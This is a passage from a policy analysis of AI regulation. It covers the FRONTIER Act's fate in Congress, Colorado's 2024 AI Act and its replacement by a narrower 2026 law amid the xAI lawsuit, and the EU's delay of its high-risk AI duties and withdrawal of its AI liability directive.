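The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed expires then. Sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress and decide which bills reach a vote, so a version with a floor has a better chance of passing the House than it had in July. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

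Democrats will still need Republican support to pass an AI bill, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto one that leaves the states free to go further. His attorney general has already said that no new AI law is needed. Republicans can no longer pass a bill overriding state AI laws without Democratic votes.

If Congress deadlocks, the state laws stay in force. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, that fallback strengthens legislators who want strict rules, because they can refuse a weak federal bill and lose little in the three states. Each state that acts gives large developers more reason to compromise. From January 1 they will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline as well as California's rules, with or without a federal law.

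## Colorado and the European Union: AI duties postponed or replaced before they applied

State laws remain the fallback if Congress deadlocks, but a state can also give up its own rules. In 2024 Colorado and the European Union (EU) each passed a law covering AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and other necessities, and each changed its law before the main duties applied. Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one. The EU kept its duties but postponed them by 12 to 16 months. It also withdrew a separate proposal on compensation for harm caused by AI and promised only to consider proposing another.

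### What Colorado passed in 2024

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on May 17, 2024, and it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing, insurance, schooling, health care, or legal or essential government services. It was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which such a system disfavors people because of race, sex, disability or a similar characteristic. The law covered this discrimination whether or not anyone intended it (The Colorado Sun, 2024).

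Developers, which make these systems, and deployers, which use them, had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the steps that would normally count as reasonable care. Developers had to give deployers the information needed to assess a system. Deployers had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's likely effects and check it every year for discrimination. They also had to tell people when a system played a substantial part in a decision about them, let them correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, let them appeal to a human.

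### A start date that left time for changes

On the day he signed the act, Polis wrote to lawmakers that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. He asked them to amend the act if the federal government did not preempt it with "a needed cohesive federal approach", as Mayer Brown (2024) reported. He had told reporters that he was comfortable with the bill because it would not apply for some time. The delay gave companies time to prepare, but it also gave opponents about 20 months to change the act.

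The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, complained that the act's definition of AI could describe all software. It also objected to the right of appeal, arguing that rejected applicants would not know whether discrimination was the cause and so could appeal any decision they disliked. A week after the signing, a group of trade associations told Polis that "the overwhelming majority of our concerns remain unaddressed" in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024).

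The industry was divided over the act. Workday, which sells hiring software, called it a "critical first step". Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the act's enforcement provisions were very weak and its exemption for small businesses too broad, but considered it as good as he could have hoped for.

### Two postponements and a lawsuit

Lawmakers failed to agree on amendments in their 2025 session. Polis called them back in August, and they moved the law's start date to June 30, 2026. He then set up a working group, which delivered a draft replacement in March 2026. According to StateScoop, legislators still had not introduced a bill based on it by late April, and their session was due to end in mid-May.

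Musk's xAI sued on April 9 to stop the act. It argued, among other things, that the act's discrimination rules would force developers to change what their models say to suit the state's views, in violation of the First Amendment. The Justice Department (2026) joined the suit on April 24, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), this was the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's order of December 2025.

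Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to suspend enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on April 27 without ruling on whether the act was constitutional. Lawmakers introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, four days later. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of both laws, told CBS News that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time".

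### What Colorado kept and dropped

The new act applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers software that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the result.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk program, impact assessment, yearly review | Deployers | Dropped |
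| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Information from developers to deployers | Yes | Yes, including notice of important updates |
| Notice that the software is in use | Yes | Yes, but a posted public notice is enough |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
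| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Any system meant to interact with consumers | Moved to a separate chatbot law |
| Legal services | Covered | Not covered |
| Banks and credit unions | Exempt if their regulators' AI rules met certain conditions | No such exemption |

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also requires deployers to explain the software's role within 30 days of an adverse decision. It adds one protection by voiding contracts in which a developer or deployer shifts the cost of its own unlawful discrimination to the other. But it exempts most health care providers and insurers from many of its duties. Only the attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation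 before taking action. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

In a made-up example of this narrowing, an employer uses software to screen 500 men and 500 women, and it advances 150 of the men and 100 of the women. The software marks people down for employment gaps, which are more common among women. Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to assess the software and check it for such patterns. Under the 2026 act, each of the 400 rejected women can learn that software played a part, correct mistakes in her record and perhaps ask for human review. Correction does not help her if her record is accurate, and she cannot see how the other 999 applicants did. She can still sue under ordinary discrimination law, as she could before either act, but she may have no reason to suspect discrimination.

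The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objected to the loss of these testing duties. The sponsors answered that people need to know how companies make decisions about them and be able to correct mistakes, and that the new duties are reasonable for businesses. This is a fair defense for individual errors, but it doesn't address a pattern that only the deployer can see.

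### A law on the books that nobody could enforce

The text of the replacement act suggests that the 2024 duties took effect on June 30, 2026 and will last until the end of the year. Most of the new act, including the repeal, takes effect only on January 1, 2027, and the legislature did not move the old start date again. In August the Colorado Attorney General (2026) cited a section "as enacted by SB24-205" as part of the authority for new rules, which suggests that the office considered the old text still valid. News reports and law firms, however, generally described the 2024 act as repealed before it took effect.

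This had little practical effect because the agreement in the xAI case barred Weiser from enforcing the act, and nobody else had the right to. The agreement also covers the act's replacement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives xAI 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for an injunction. Weiser may not act on violations that occur before the judge decides that request or within 14 days afterward.

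Suppose the state adopts its rules on December 20, 2026, xAI files on January 17, and the judge rules on April 1. The attorney general could act only on violations after April 15, so the state could never take enforcement action against a company for ignoring the new act in February. If xAI never filed, because the new act had removed most of what it objected to, the order would have no end date, and the parties would probably have to ask the judge to lift it.

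### Why Colorado changed its law

Federal pressure probably affected the timing of the new act more than its content. The working group had finished its draft before xAI sued, and McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* notes that the new act reflects the group's recommendations. But legislators had passed up two chances to amend the original act, and they introduced the final bill only after the federal government had joined the lawsuit. The session was also about to end and the original act was due to take effect in June, so it is hard to separate the effect of federal pressure from that of these deadlines.

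Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's agreement to delay its own AI law among the concerns that led to the change. The EU reached that agreement in May 2026, after the working group had reported, so it cannot have prompted the group's work. The EU's earlier plans for a delay could have influenced that work.

The FTC's July proposal still targeted Colorado regulations that the state had already voted to repeal, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

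### A third request for delay

By October the narrower act also faced pressure for delay. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to wait at least 12 months after publishing the final rules before applying them. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind future decisions. His concern was reasonable, since Weiser's last term ends in January 2027 and his successor will decide which cases to bring.

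They also disagreed about when software influences a decision. The draft rules presume that it did if the decision-maker saw the software's output and made a matching decision, though a company can rebut this with evidence. Crenshaw objected that a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. But without some presumption, an employer could have a manager approve every ranking and then claim that the manager decided alone. EPIC and two other consumer groups complained that the draft already left deployers ways to avoid responsibility.

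On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the act to take effect on January 1. If it does, its shorter list of duties will apply 11 months after the 2024 act's duties were due to start.

### Why missing standards delayed the EU's rules

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and schooling were due to apply on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, a year later. Makers of these systems must test them for risks, keep records and design them so that people can supervise their use.

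Lawmakers wrote these duties in general terms, requiring for example an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and expected technical standards to supply the detail. In 2023 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the work by April 2025. The bodies missed that date by a wide margin. The standards are voluntary, but regulators will presume that companies following them comply with the law. Without standards, each company would have had to decide what was appropriate and risk a fine if regulators disagreed. The Commission added to the uncertainty by missing its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

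In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI duties. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the package as a retreat from fundamental rights. Their objection to delaying the AI duties was reasonable, because the law let companies comply without the standards. Company employees also sit on the committees that write the standards, so tying the delay to them could reward companies for working slowly.

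### Fixed dates instead of a link to the standards

The Commission proposed to start the duties after it confirmed that standards or other adequate guidance were available. Companies would then have had 6 months to comply for uses such as hiring and 12 months for AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, the duties would have begun on December 2, 2027 for the first group and August 2, 2028 for the second.

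The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, dropped the link and made the two final deadlines the start dates, so that companies would know in advance when the duties would apply. This ruled out an earlier start. Under the Commission's version, a confirmation on January 1, 2027 would have started the hiring rules on July 1, five months before the fixed date. But companies would have had only six months' notice, and the Commission would have faced lobbying over whether the standards were good enough.

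The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original duties would have started six days later. Because those duties would have applied by default, people who wanted a delay had to get a law passed in time. Opponents of a delay in Congress would similarly benefit from the default if a federal bill had to pass before a state law took effect.

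Lawmakers also used the amendment to ban AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, starting December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Public anger had grown early that year after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people. The ban addresses a serious harm, but it doesn't protect people whom a hiring system rejects unfairly.

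During the delay, EU data protection law still restricts decisions made entirely by machines, and discrimination law still applies. But the AI Act generally stops member countries from adding their own restrictions on AI systems, except for some purposes such as protecting workers. A company could argue that this limit already applies even though the EU's own duties do not yet, which would leave a regulatory gap like the one preemption creates in the United States.

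The delay may also exempt some systems even after the duties begin. Under the 2024 text, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The Commission proposed postponing this cutoff along with the duties. A hiring system launched in early 2027 could then avoid the duties unless its design changes significantly.

### The liability proposal that the EU withdrew

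The AI Act sets rules for companies but gives injured people little help in winning compensation. In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make such claims easier. Someone who sues over harm from AI usually has to prove that a company was at fault and that its fault caused the system's harmful output, which is hard without access to the system. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that the company's fault caused the output.

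In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. Axel Voss, the Parliament's lead member on the directive, opposed the withdrawal. The Commission's 2026 work program contained no successor.

The revised product liability directive that the EU adopted in 2024 only partly makes up for the withdrawal. It treats software, including AI, as a product and helps injured people obtain evidence, and it applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. The Commission had proposed it together with the withdrawn directive in 2022 because the two covered different harms. The product rules cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, so they would not help a person whom a biased system had refused a job. That person has to rely on national law,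 which differs among the 27 member countries.

The delay to the AI Act makes this loss somewhat worse, because until December 2027 companies will not have to keep many of the records that a claimant would want to see.

### Comparing a delay, a repeal and a withdrawal

In these cases, people lost protections that lawmakers had promised but that had not yet taken effect, whereas the borrowers whose banks the OCC exempted from state law lost protections already in force. The three decisions differ in what happens if lawmakers do nothing more.

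| | EU high-risk duties | Colorado's 2024 act | EU liability directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Moved to fixed dates | Repealed for a narrower act | Withdrawn before adoption |
| Next date | December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 | January 1, 2027 | None |
| If lawmakers do nothing more | The high-risk duties begin | The narrower duties begin | National liability laws continue |
| To get back what was dropped | No new law needed | A new state law | A new proposal, then agreement by Parliament and Council |

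Suppose the original duties in Colorado and the EU would give the public the same benefit every year, and count ten years from the original start date. The EU's 16-month delay for uses such as hiring leaves 8.7 years of duties. Colorado's narrower replacement starts 11 months late and leaves 9.1 years, so it matches the EU's delayed duties only if it gives at least 95 percent of the original benefit each year. If the EU postponed its duties by another 16 months, 7.3 years would remain, and Colorado's act would need to give only 81 percent.

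These figures rest on the assumption that the original duties were worth having. Someone who agrees with the Colorado Technology Association that the duties would mostly have burdened ordinary software would prefer the repeal and see the EU's delay as only postponing the burden. Even for opponents of the duties, a fixed date has a drawback, because companies must decide whether to spend money preparing for duties that lawmakers may postpone again. Colorado postponed its date once and then replaced the act, so companies that waited avoided paying for impact assessments that were never required.
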